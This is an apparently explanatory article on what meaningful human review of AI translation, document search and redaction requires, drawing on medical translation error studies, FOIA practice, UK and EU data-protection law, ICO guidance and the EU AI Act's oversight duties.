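# Human oversight of AI translation, search and redaction: what meaningful review requires

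## What does a person oversee when AI translates, searches or redacts documents?

Human oversight of AI document work means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct, override or stop a system that handles documents for them. The main tasks are translating text, finding relevant documents in a large collection, and redaction, which means permanently removing protected information from a document before its release. Hospitals, courts, law firms and public-records offices use AI for at least one of these tasks. Laws, professional standards or an organisation's own policies often require a person to approve the result, but whether that person could notice a mistake depends heavily on the task.

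Two American procedures generate much of the searching and redacting. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, lets almost anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, such as those for personal privacy and national security. Discovery, as U.S. Courts' *Discovery* defines it, is how lawyers preparing for trial learn about their opponent's case, partly by requesting documents. Either can require a small staff to review more material than it can read. Adam Marshall, who litigates FOIA requests for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the public filed a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, a million more than a decade earlier. Meanwhile, OGIS, the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes, counted 16% fewer full-time FOIA staff at 25 departments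 and agencies than the year before.

### Translation

Machine translation includes dedicated services such as Google Translate and DeepL as well as chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hospitals are interested in using it for patients' take-home instructions, because a professional translation commonly takes days and patients need the instructions when they leave. Courts have moved more slowly. In *Machine Translation*, a guide for American state courts, Spulak (2025) accepts it for simple directions around the courthouse and for first drafts of forms or transcripts, which a professional legal translator must then review. In Spulak's example, a person who relies on a wrongly translated hearing date misses the hearing and may lose the case by default or face arrest.

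Dangerous translation errors usually read well. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, ran 310 German radiology reports through DeepL and had eight radiologists compare the English with the originals. The radiologists rated the translations good or excellent in 65% of their evaluations, but they also found that "Mehrsklerosierung", a term for increased hardening of tissue, had become "multiple sclerosis", a neurological disease. A doctor who read only the English report would see an ordinary diagnosis. On the 30 reports that all eight radiologists read, none of the automated quality scores tested identified the translations needing review reliably better than chance.

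How often such errors occur varies widely by language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human translations of 148 passages from instructions issued by Seattle Children's Hospital. Professional translators scored both versions of each passage without knowing which was which. In Spanish, 7% of the AI translations and 7% of the human ones contained an error serious enough to affect care. In Vietnamese the share was 41% for the AI and 14% for the human translators, in Chinese 52% and 20%, and in Somali 92% and 13%. One error deleted the sentence telling a sick child to take rescue medication, and another turned "changes in sensation" after surgery into "changes in poetry".

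The Seattle team tested a dedicated translation engine, and newer language models may do better. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged a language model's translations of 100 discharge instructions accurate. This is consistent with the Seattle result for Spanish, but a hospital can't infer from it that the same model is accurate in Somali.

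Only a person who reads both languages can catch a fluent mistranslation. Spulak quotes the American Translators Association's warning that "if you cannot read both languages, you will never know if it guessed correctly." The guide also describes a court that tried out a translation tool that kept rendering "court" as a place for playing sports. The result confused the public, and the staff could not work out why because none of them spoke the language.

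### Search

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is the use of machine learning, and now generative AI, to sort documents by relevance. In its classic form, people label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses those labels to rank or tag the rest. Litigators developed TAR for discovery, and FOIA offices have since adopted it, as GovCIO Media's *How Tech-Assisted Review is Transforming FOIA* describes. One in five agencies now reports some use of machine learning or AI in FOIA processing, according to FOIA Advisor. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses a platform with a feature that draws on reviewers' past decisions. The feature can then "independently" tag documents as relevant or not, according to the department's privacy analysis, quoted in FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. These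 tags help determine what the requester or the opposing lawyer will see.

Search software can return irrelevant documents or miss relevant ones, and people are much more likely to notice the first kind of error. When someone opens an irrelevant document, they see the mistake and put it aside. A missed document goes into the discard set, the supposedly irrelevant material that nobody normally reads, so even a mistake that would be obvious to any reader usually goes unnoticed. Sometimes an outsider knows enough to object. Michael Sarich, FOIA director at the Department of Veterans Affairs, said on a panel covered by GovCIO Media that some requesters come back asking for specific records because they know the agency has them. Requesters without that inside knowledge can't identify which records are missing.

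Two measures capture the two kinds of error. Recall is the share of the items that the system should have found that it did find. Precision is the share of the items it found that were correct. Suppose a collection contains 100 relevant documents, and the software returns 120 documents, of which 90 are relevant:

- recall = 90 / 100 = 90%
- precision = 90 / 120 = 75%

A reviewer loses some time reading the 30 wrongly returned documents, but the 10 missed ones may include the email that decides the lawsuit. Raising one measure also tends to lower the other. Software that returned the whole collection would score 100% on recall but be useless, because a person would still have to read everything.

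Precision is easy to measure by reading the 120 documents and counting the relevant ones. Recall is hard to measure because its denominator is the number of relevant documents in the entire collection, which nobody knows outside a textbook example. People have to estimate that number, for example by sampling the discard set to measure elusion, the share of the set that is relevant.

Having a person read everything is not a safe alternative, because human readers miss documents too, just as the professional translators in Seattle made some dangerous errors. John Facciola, a retired magistrate judge on the same panel as Sarich, argued that research by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack had established "beyond question" that technology-assisted review is more accurate than manual review. That wording is strong, since the comparison depends on the collection and on how carefully people set up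 the software. But a fair judgement of an AI system compares it with what people would actually have achieved.

### Redaction

AI redaction tools scan a document for protected material and suggest what to black out. According to Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, Customs and Border Protection planned to have Google's AI recommend redactions to FOIA officers, and DHS expected to use AI on 100,000 to 140,000 requests by the end of September 2026, with employees reviewing the cases afterwards. The Interior Department uses Microsoft tools to redact potential attorney-client material, and the Justice Department uses another product to redact video. The redacted material goes to someone outside the agency, often the public, and the agency cannot reliably recall it.

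Recall and precision also apply to redaction. If a file names 100 people whom the law protects, even software with 90% recall misses ten of them, and the agency publishes their names. If precision is low, the agency withholds text that the public has a right to read. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told FedScoop that agencies already redact too much and that software trained on their past responses would do the same. Her reasoning is sound, but it was a prediction about a DHS tool that the department had not yet used.

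Some protected information, such as a Social Security number, is recognisable by its format, but a reviewer can only tell that a name belongs to an informant or a victim by knowing who the person is. In the winter of 2025–26, the Justice Department released its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They included police reports that named several of his victims, some of whom had never identified themselves publicly, according to The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts*. The article describes a review by hundreds of lawyers and does not mention AI. The reviewers may not have known the victims' names, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since bank account and Social Security numbers were left unredacted too. Congress had also given the department only 30 days to handle millions of pages.

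Reporters found many needless redactions in the same files. These are harder for an outsider to prove because the requester can't see the blacked-out text and has to guess what it says.

### Four points at which a person can act

People can first oversee the system when they configure it, before it handles any real document. They choose the product, supply glossaries or examples, define what counts as relevant or protected, and test the results. The Seattle hospital gave its translation engine between 216 and 1,917 professionally translated documents per language, then had bilingual staff compare the output with and without this extra material. Only the Vietnamese improved, so the hospital kept the standard version for the other languages. The vendor had not enabled customization for Somali, the language in which the engine later did worst. Arizona Courts (2025) had a certified translator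 score Spanish output from a language model and from Microsoft's translator, without knowing which system had produced it. The language model scored higher, averaging 3.75 out of 5. Outscoring another system does not make a system good enough for every document, and a test like this may lead people to decide against using AI for a particular language or type of record.

Most people picture human oversight as per-item review, in which a person checks every document, passage or redaction. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two ways of arranging it. The person can be a gate, so that nothing goes out without their approval, or a switch, so that output goes out by default unless they intervene. A FOIA officer who must sign off on each proposed redaction is a gate. If software tags documents as irrelevant and no one has to confirm the tags, the officer is at best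 a switch.

People can also check a validation sample, a random selection of items, to estimate how often the system errs. A sample of 200 translated letters may show that the engine repeatedly mistranslates dosages, and someone can then change the engine or stop using it. The sample won't catch individual errors in the thousands of letters left out of it. Baum and Laux point out that the number of hours between output and review matters less than whether the reviewer can still intervene before the output takes effect. Reviewers who check a sample on Friday morning can hold back a release due that afternoon, while a monthly audit of letters already sent can only improve future letters.

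The remaining form of oversight is correction after a complaint. FOIA gives requesters a right of appeal, and agencies received 32,059 appeals in fiscal 2025, 59% more than the year before, according to the Justice Department's *Summary Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published* (2026). Those figures cover all appeals and don't separate out any that concerned AI. Spulak recommends that courts set up a grievance procedure for machine translation and record the system's inputs and outputs, because otherwise nobody can establish later what a litigant was told. But complaints depend on someone noticing an error, and the people best placed to notice are often outside the organisation. Complaints also come late. In the Epstein case, the Justice Department took down many of the faulty files and began republishing them, while a lawyer for some of the women called the harm "permanent and irreparable".

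An organisation can combine several forms of oversight. In one case from the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*, the court in Orange County, California, customised a Microsoft translator for Spanish and Vietnamese, hired certified translators for quality control, tracked the errors they found and put disclaimers on the translated documents.

### Nominal and substantive review

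Putting a person at one of these points does not guarantee useful review. Review is nominal when the person approves the output without the time, information, skill or authority to find and change errors. In a substantive review, the person checks the output against the source, or against the rule it must meet, and can change it before it takes effect.

Suppose the instruction that lost its sentence about rescue medication had been translated into Somali. A nurse who reads no Somali sees a tidy page with the right patient's name on it and clicks "approve". This review is nominal, however conscientious the nurse is. A qualified Somali translator does a substantive review by comparing the two texts, noticing the missing sentence and adding it before anyone prints the page. The hospital's computer may well log both reviews in the same way, as an approval with a name and a time.

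In Baum and Laux's terms, the nurse is a gate, because the page would never have reached the family without the nurse's click. But the nurse catches no errors just by clicking, which is why Baum and Laux insist that people need the capacity, information and authority to make their position effective. Regulators and courts have turned this demand into tests of their own. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight produces an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

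Reviewers need more than skill. An experienced FOIA officer who knows what an exemption covers will still approve redactions unread if the queue is long enough. FedScoop reports that more than 600 government information specialists, the people who do this work, have left the federal government since the start of the second Trump administration, nearly 100 of them from DHS. Kunkler worries that those who remain cannot check an AI's work carefully while their managers press them to be efficient. Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

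## What separates substantive review from a rubber stamp?

The nurse who approves a Somali page without reading Somali has reviewed it in name only. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK has the most developed test for distinguishing such approval from real review. It restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone, and an organisation could evade the restriction by having someone click "approve". Regulators have therefore had to explain what a person must do before a decision counts as a human one. They had loan refusals and job rejections in mind, so only parts of the test apply to document work such as translation and redaction.

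### Decisions that nobody takes

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's interests. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that for two of the three exceptions, this includes a chance to contest the decision with a human being.

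The Regulation does not define "solely", the word that largely determines which decisions Article 22 covers. In joint guidelines of 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected the literal reading, under which any employee's click would be enough to take a decision outside the article.

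In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The law firm Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the AP concluded these decisions lacked meaningful human involvement. Uber has appealed. On the AP's account, the decisions were fully automated, which makes this an easy case. It is harder to judge whether human involvement was meaningful when a person approved each decision.

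The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. A British organisation may now automate many significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity.

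Unlike the EU text, Article 22A also defines a solely automated decision, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A British organisation can therefore involve a person properly, or accept that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. A rubber stamp is not meaningful involvement, so an organisation that relies on one still needs to provide the safeguards.

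### Five criteria for the person in the middle

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 that explains what "meaningful" requires. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the person involved should:

1. assess the decision at a point where doing so can actually affect the outcome;
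2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision rests.

The ICO describes the list as non-exhaustive and expects reviewers to apply it every time they make a decision about a person.

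A reviewer can meet most of these criteria and still fail. A junior benefits officer may understand the software well and see that it has misjudged a claim, but lack the authority to depart from its recommendation without a manager's permission. If the manager sees only a score and a name, the manager has the authority but not the data. Neither of them has reviewed the claim in the ICO's sense, although both have handled it.

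The reviewer also has to step in before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time, and no human looks at a case unless the customer challenges the result. The ICO says this process lacks meaningful human involvement. The possibility of a later appeal does not make the original decision a human one, although a right of appeal is valuable and Article 22C requires one for automated decisions.

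Designing the system doesn't count as review either. The ICO reasons that design happens long before the organisation makes any decision about a particular person, so the designer cannot alter a specific outcome. Entering the data also doesn't count if the software then makes the decision. By this standard, an organisation that spends months testing a tool and choosing its settings has done useful work but hasn't reviewed anyone's case.

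The draft also treats ad hoc spot-checks as insufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement. The law is meant to protect each person about whom an organisation makes a decision, so a supervisor's check of one benefit claim does little for someone else whose claim a computer wrongly refused. Validation samples serve a different purpose, and whether they can ever replace reading everything is a separate dispute.

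The ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved. Its draft does not specify what the record should contain, but a name and time alone would not distinguish the nurse from a qualified translator.

The draft sets no minimum reading time or minimum override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject), and its examples leave some hard cases open. In one, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement but doesn't say what the review consisted of. The manager would have exercised judgement by asking whether the clock was faulty or the employee had permission to come in late, but would have repeated the machine's work by only confirming that the system counted enough late arrivals. The five criteria seem to distinguish between these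 two kinds of review, but the example doesn't specify which one took place.

The ICO's new guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's legal commentary, *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, expected the final version that summer. In July, however, the ICO's *Technology* web page, which lists guidance in development, gave the date as "Winter 2026", and on 13 November the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still called the guidance "forthcoming". The previous guidance remains available until the ICO finalises the new text. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, whereas the guidance is not binding.

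The details could change, but the central idea seems likely to remain. The ICO was telling organisations that human involvement must be more than token before Parliament wrote "meaningful" into the law. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the ICO also said in its November report that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules.

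### The candidates marked red

Hiring best illustrates the difference. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to employers about the software they use to sift job applications. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* gives the dates, and SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) says that more than 30 employers took part, all voluntarily. Evidence from a small group of volunteers can show how a process that looks like human review goes wrong, but not how common a practice is across the economy.

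The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the resulting report, describes evidence indicating that employers were in practice using their tools to make solely automated decisions, though most of them believed the tools only supported decisions. Hiring managers looked at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected by hand who would go through to the next stage. When there were many applications, employers could not consistently show what stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores, and the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the low scorers' answers.

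In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all of the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO says the manager has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions even though a person clicked on each one.

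This manager apparently had the necessary information and, as far as the case shows, the authority to promote a red candidate, but didn't look at the answers. A checklist of qualifications and permissions would therefore have missed the problem. The same manager, using the same software, may also have reviewed the green candidates well. An employer therefore can't call its process "human-reviewed" based on how it handles the candidates it likes, and the ICO insists that meaningful involvement must extend to every candidate.

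The recruitment study also gives reason to distrust what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they check automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study would presumably have said that they check outputs too. The assessment also notes that only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. It suggests that the figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement and organisations label them "decision support". Judging by the recruitment study, some of those labels are wrong.

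A very similar problem can arise when a person reviews the results of an AI search, although the ICO was writing about job applicants and has not applied its finding to documents. Suppose that software ranks 10,000 documents by relevance, and a lawyer carefully reads the top 1,000 and rejects 200. The override rate in the log is 20%, which looks like vigorous scrutiny, but all 200 corrections run in the same direction. The lawyer can remove a document that the software ranked too high, but cannot include one that it ranked 4,000th. The software's score is final for the other 9,000 documents, as it was for the red candidates.

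The ICO's remedy for job applications, a human on every case, can't simply be applied to document search. Unlike job applicants, documents have no claim to fair consideration, and reading all 10,000 would defeat the purpose of the search. But the same objection applies to describing the work as "reviewed by a lawyer" when the lawyer saw only what the machine had recommended.

### The organisation around the reviewer

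The ICO's criteria mostly describe the individual reviewer. The AP, the authority that fined Uber, took a wider view in guidance on meaningful human intervention that it published in July 2025. It has four parts:

- **People:** whether reviewers have the knowledge, authority and independence to reach their own judgement, and how far they tend to defer to the system.
- **Technology and design:** whether the system gives reviewers the information they need and presents it without steering them towards its own answer.
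- **Process:** when the reviewer comes in, and whether there is enough time to do the work.
- **Governance:** who is responsible for the arrangement, and how the organisation trains reviewers and monitors whether their involvement works.

This is useful because another manager in the same position might well have skipped the red candidates too, so laziness may not be the explanation. Under the Dutch scheme, one would also ask why the dashboard sorted people into colours that make it easy to skip some of them, how many applications the manager had to finish that day, and whether anyone ever checked that managers opened the red files. The Dutch document is guidance and, like the British draft, doesn't bind courts.

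The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings bind courts across the EU, has dealt with a related problem, in which the person who reviews the output works for a different organisation from the one that produced it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain its calculation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but did not disclose the weights it had used. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

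The court rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the protection would have a gap, because the lender making the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not have made a decision.

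The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. How lenders respond to the score therefore matters, and calling it a "recommendation" or having a bank employee make the final decision does not settle the question. If lenders often approved loans to people with poor scores because they had weighed other evidence, the argument that the score was the decision would be much weaker. The judgment does not bind British courts, since it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

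### When a document tool falls under these rules

Most translations, searches and redactions are not significant decisions about a person. Translating directions to a courtroom is not such a decision, and neither is ranking the emails in a contract dispute, even if a mistake could have serious consequences. Articles 22 and 22A do not apply just because a document contains someone's name. An organisation may still have to arrange review under other rules, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems.

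Under the ICO's draft, a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, so software that applies a rule fixed by a human does not make a decision. The ICO's example is a shop that accepts certain payment cards and uses a machine to reject the rest. By that reasoning, a redaction tool that blacks out every string in the format of a National Insurance number is probably just applying a rule, while a tool that identifies which person named in a file is a confidential informant seems closer to evaluating someone. The ICO does not discuss redaction, so this is an inference from its example.

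The rules are much more likely to apply when a document is used to make a decision about the person it describes. For example, software might translate an asylum seeker's statement for a caseworker who can't read the original. Some of the law here is settled. Granting or refusing asylum changes a person's legal status, so the decision is significant, as is a decision on benefits or a visa. If no human is meaningfully involved in the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR or its British successors apply. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and that duty covers a translated statement however the decision is made.

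Whether translation software makes a decision is open to argument, but it probably doesn't when a caseworker reads the translation, interviews the applicant, weighs the other evidence and then decides. The translation is only material for the caseworker's conclusion about the applicant. One could object that the ICO expects the decision-maker to take the relevant data into account, and that a caseworker who reads a mistranslation has weighed a statement the applicant never made. But caseworkers have always depended on human interpreters, who also make mistakes, and nobody thinks this makes the interpreter the decision-maker. It seems better to treat a mistranslation as a serious failure of accuracy and fairness.

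Suppose that a second program compares the translated statement with the applicant's earlier interview and gives the applicant a low credibility score, and that caseworkers nearly always follow these scores. This looks much more like SCHUFA, because the score evaluates a person and largely determines what happens to them. The translation is still only an input, but an error in it could create the contradiction that causes the claim to fail. A reviewer who sees only the English text would find the same contradiction and agree with the score. Although no regulator or court cited here has said so, meaningful human involvement probably requires someone in the process who can check the original statement.

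A search can raise the same difficulty. If software picks out the "relevant" pages of a 600-page benefits file but omits the consultant's letter that supports the claim, the official may carefully weigh everything on the screen and still reach the decision that the selection made likely. A court's view of whether the selection largely determined the outcome would presumably depend on whether the official could open the rest of the file and whether officials ever did.

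Redaction is the most speculative case. The ICO lists reputation among the interests to consider when judging whether a decision has a significant effect. If a British public authority let software choose which names to black out and published the result unread, a person whose name was left visible could argue that the software had made a significant decision about them. The authority would reply that the software had made a decision about a document. That reply has some force, but less if the software had to determine who the person was before deciding whether to hide the name.

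## Which laws and standards require human oversight of document tools?

The GDPR and its British successors regulate decisions, and their strictest rules stop applying once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and requires human oversight of those it classes as high-risk. A system remains high-risk even when people supervise it. Whether a translation, search or redaction tool needs oversight under the Act depends on what its maker intends it for, and most document tools are not in the high-risk class. American federal agencies follow a White House memorandum that is stricter about translation. The UK has no statute comparable to the AI Act.

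### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, and must supply it in a way that gives them five abilities.

Overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot malfunctions. For a translation engine, the most important limitation may be that its accuracy varies by language. The Seattle hospital's results would give a caseworker reason to trust a Spanish translation much more than a Somali one, but few buyers can run such a test themselves. The provider may not know how accuracy varies either, if it built its product on another company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs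 in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this problem with a bank's software and compliance teams. They concluded that when a model's developer doesn't disclose enough, companies further down the supply chain lack the information too, and the organisation using the finished tool may struggle to oversee it.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it.

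The next ability, correctly interpreting the output, matters most when the output is a number. Search software may give a document a relevance score of 0.7. A caseworker could easily read that as a 70% chance that the document is relevant, when it may only mean that the software ranked the document above one that scored 0.6.

Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Overriding a translation requires someone who can read the original or order another translation. To override a search ranking, overseers need access to the lowest-ranked documents, so they cannot do it if the software hides those documents, even if their job description includes it.

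The last ability is to intervene in the system or halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar. For example, an office that discovers at noon that its redaction software no longer recognises surnames needs to stop the afternoon's release. In a safe state, the files in the queue would stay unpublished.

All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Baum and Laux class this kind of oversight as a switch rather than a gate, so requiring a signature does not provide it. They add that one person may hold both roles. Organisations have to treat this as a design problem, because a caseworker who approves translations all day is badly placed to notice that the engine has become worse at Somali.

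Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies generally have to describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Article 26 does not mention time to read, although "support" could plausibly include it.

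Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, doubts that anyone outside an organisation can verify that it meets these duties. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can see that the organisation assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person is capable of overriding a wrong output. This is somewhat too pessimistic, since a regulator could give reviewers some faulty output and count how much of it they catch. But Articles 14 and 26 don't require such a test, and an organisation that never runs one may not know whether its reviewers are capable of overriding wrong outputs.

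### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Once the duties apply, fines for breaching them can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

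According to Bauer, the amending regulation that postponed the deadline entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original date. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The wording of Article 14 has not changed since 2024, according to euaiact.com's page on *Article 14*.

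Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers every AI tool that an organisation uses, including the simplest translator. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council judged this too strict for smaller firms, and now require organisations only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. A short course on machine translation might meet this requirement, even if the staff who take it never check a translation.

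### Are document tools high-risk?

Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive and does not include translation, document search or redaction as such. A document tool is covered only if its provider intends it for one of the listed uses. For example, the employment entry covers software that filters CVs because it includes systems that analyse and filter job applications. No entry covers a hospital's tool for translating discharge instructions, although its errors may be more dangerous. That tool could be high-risk only by another route, such as the one for medical devices.

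The AI Act does not require human oversight of TAR in discovery either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains, in its part on Annex III, that the entry on justice covers tools used by judges or on their behalf. The parties to a lawsuit and their lawyers act for themselves, so their use of TAR is not covered. No Annex III entry covers the release of public records either.

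The AI Act treats a court program as high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case, identifies relevant precedents for the judge and suggests how they apply, but not if it only anonymises judgments. Recital 61 lists anonymisation among the "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Anonymisation does not affect the judgment itself, but someone whose name the program leaves in a published judgment may suffer far more than a litigant whose judge received a poor list of precedents. The AI Act's oversight duties do not protect that person, though data protection law still does.

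Ordinary search by keyword or area of law also falls outside the high-risk category, because the European Commission regards it as mere retrieval. A search tool becomes high-risk when it interprets what it retrieves, for example by choosing precedents to fit the facts a judge enters. Many newer tools let users describe a problem in ordinary language and receive a summary of the relevant law, so courts may have more high-risk search tools than they realize.

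### The exemptions for small tasks

Even a tool intended for a listed use can leave the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
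- performs a task that is only preparatory to an assessment.

Recital 53's examples cover much of the document work in an office. Its examples of narrow procedural tasks include sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. Its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching, processing text and speech, and the "translation of initial documents". Recitals help courts interpret the Act but do not create exemptions, and the Commission's guidelines are a non-binding draft.

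An example from the European Commission shows that a small feature can be enough to lose the exemption. An immigration authority's software scans visa files, converts them to text, marks exact duplicates and sorts the contents into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "translations". This could be a narrow procedural task, provided the software does not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, or label any of them "useful" or "less useful". A tired official may never open the documents labelled "less useful". Candidates marked red in the employers' software that the ICO studied could be overlooked in much the same way.

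Recital 53 treats translation leniently, assuming that a preparatory task has very little effect on the assessment that follows. That is plausible for a birth certificate, from which the caseworker needs a name, a date and a place, but much less so for an asylum seeker's account of why she fled, which may be the main evidence in her case. The recital does not define "initial documents", and the Commission insists that the exemptions be read narrowly, for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. A court could therefore hold that translating the birth certificate is preparatory but translating the account is not.

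The opposite reading has some support too. The European Commission does not class plain transcription of court hearings as high-risk, because it involves no analysis of the facts or the law. The Commission does acknowledge that inaccurate transcripts may affect people's fundamental rights. A provider of translation software would surely make the same argument for its product.

The provider cannot present the translator as a harmless first step if the translated account goes into a second program that scores the applicant's credibility. The Commission assesses several components as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Systems on the Annex III list never qualify for the exemptions if they profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour.

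Human involvement does not do much to keep a provider's system out of the high-risk class either. Bauer reads the draft as saying that a system stays in that class if the person involved cannot overturn its output, which suggests that a person who can overturn it would take the system out. The European Commission is stricter. It says that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III, and that a provider cannot earn an exemption simply by requiring it. At most, the way people use the system can help to show that its task is procedural or preparatory. The Commission's position seems right, since otherwise a provider could avoid the duty to make oversight effective by promising some oversight.

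Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, subject to supervision by national authorities. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, notes that providers claiming the exemption must document their assessment and make an entry in a public database. General-purpose tools are harder to classify. If a company markets its chatbot as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. An immigration office that gives an ordinary translation tool a high-risk purpose may legally become its provider, and would then have the duties in Article 14 as well as those in Article 26.

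### American federal agencies

In the United States, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) applies this label when an AI tool's output is a principal basis for an agency decision or action that is legally binding or materially affects certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to government services. As in the EU, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

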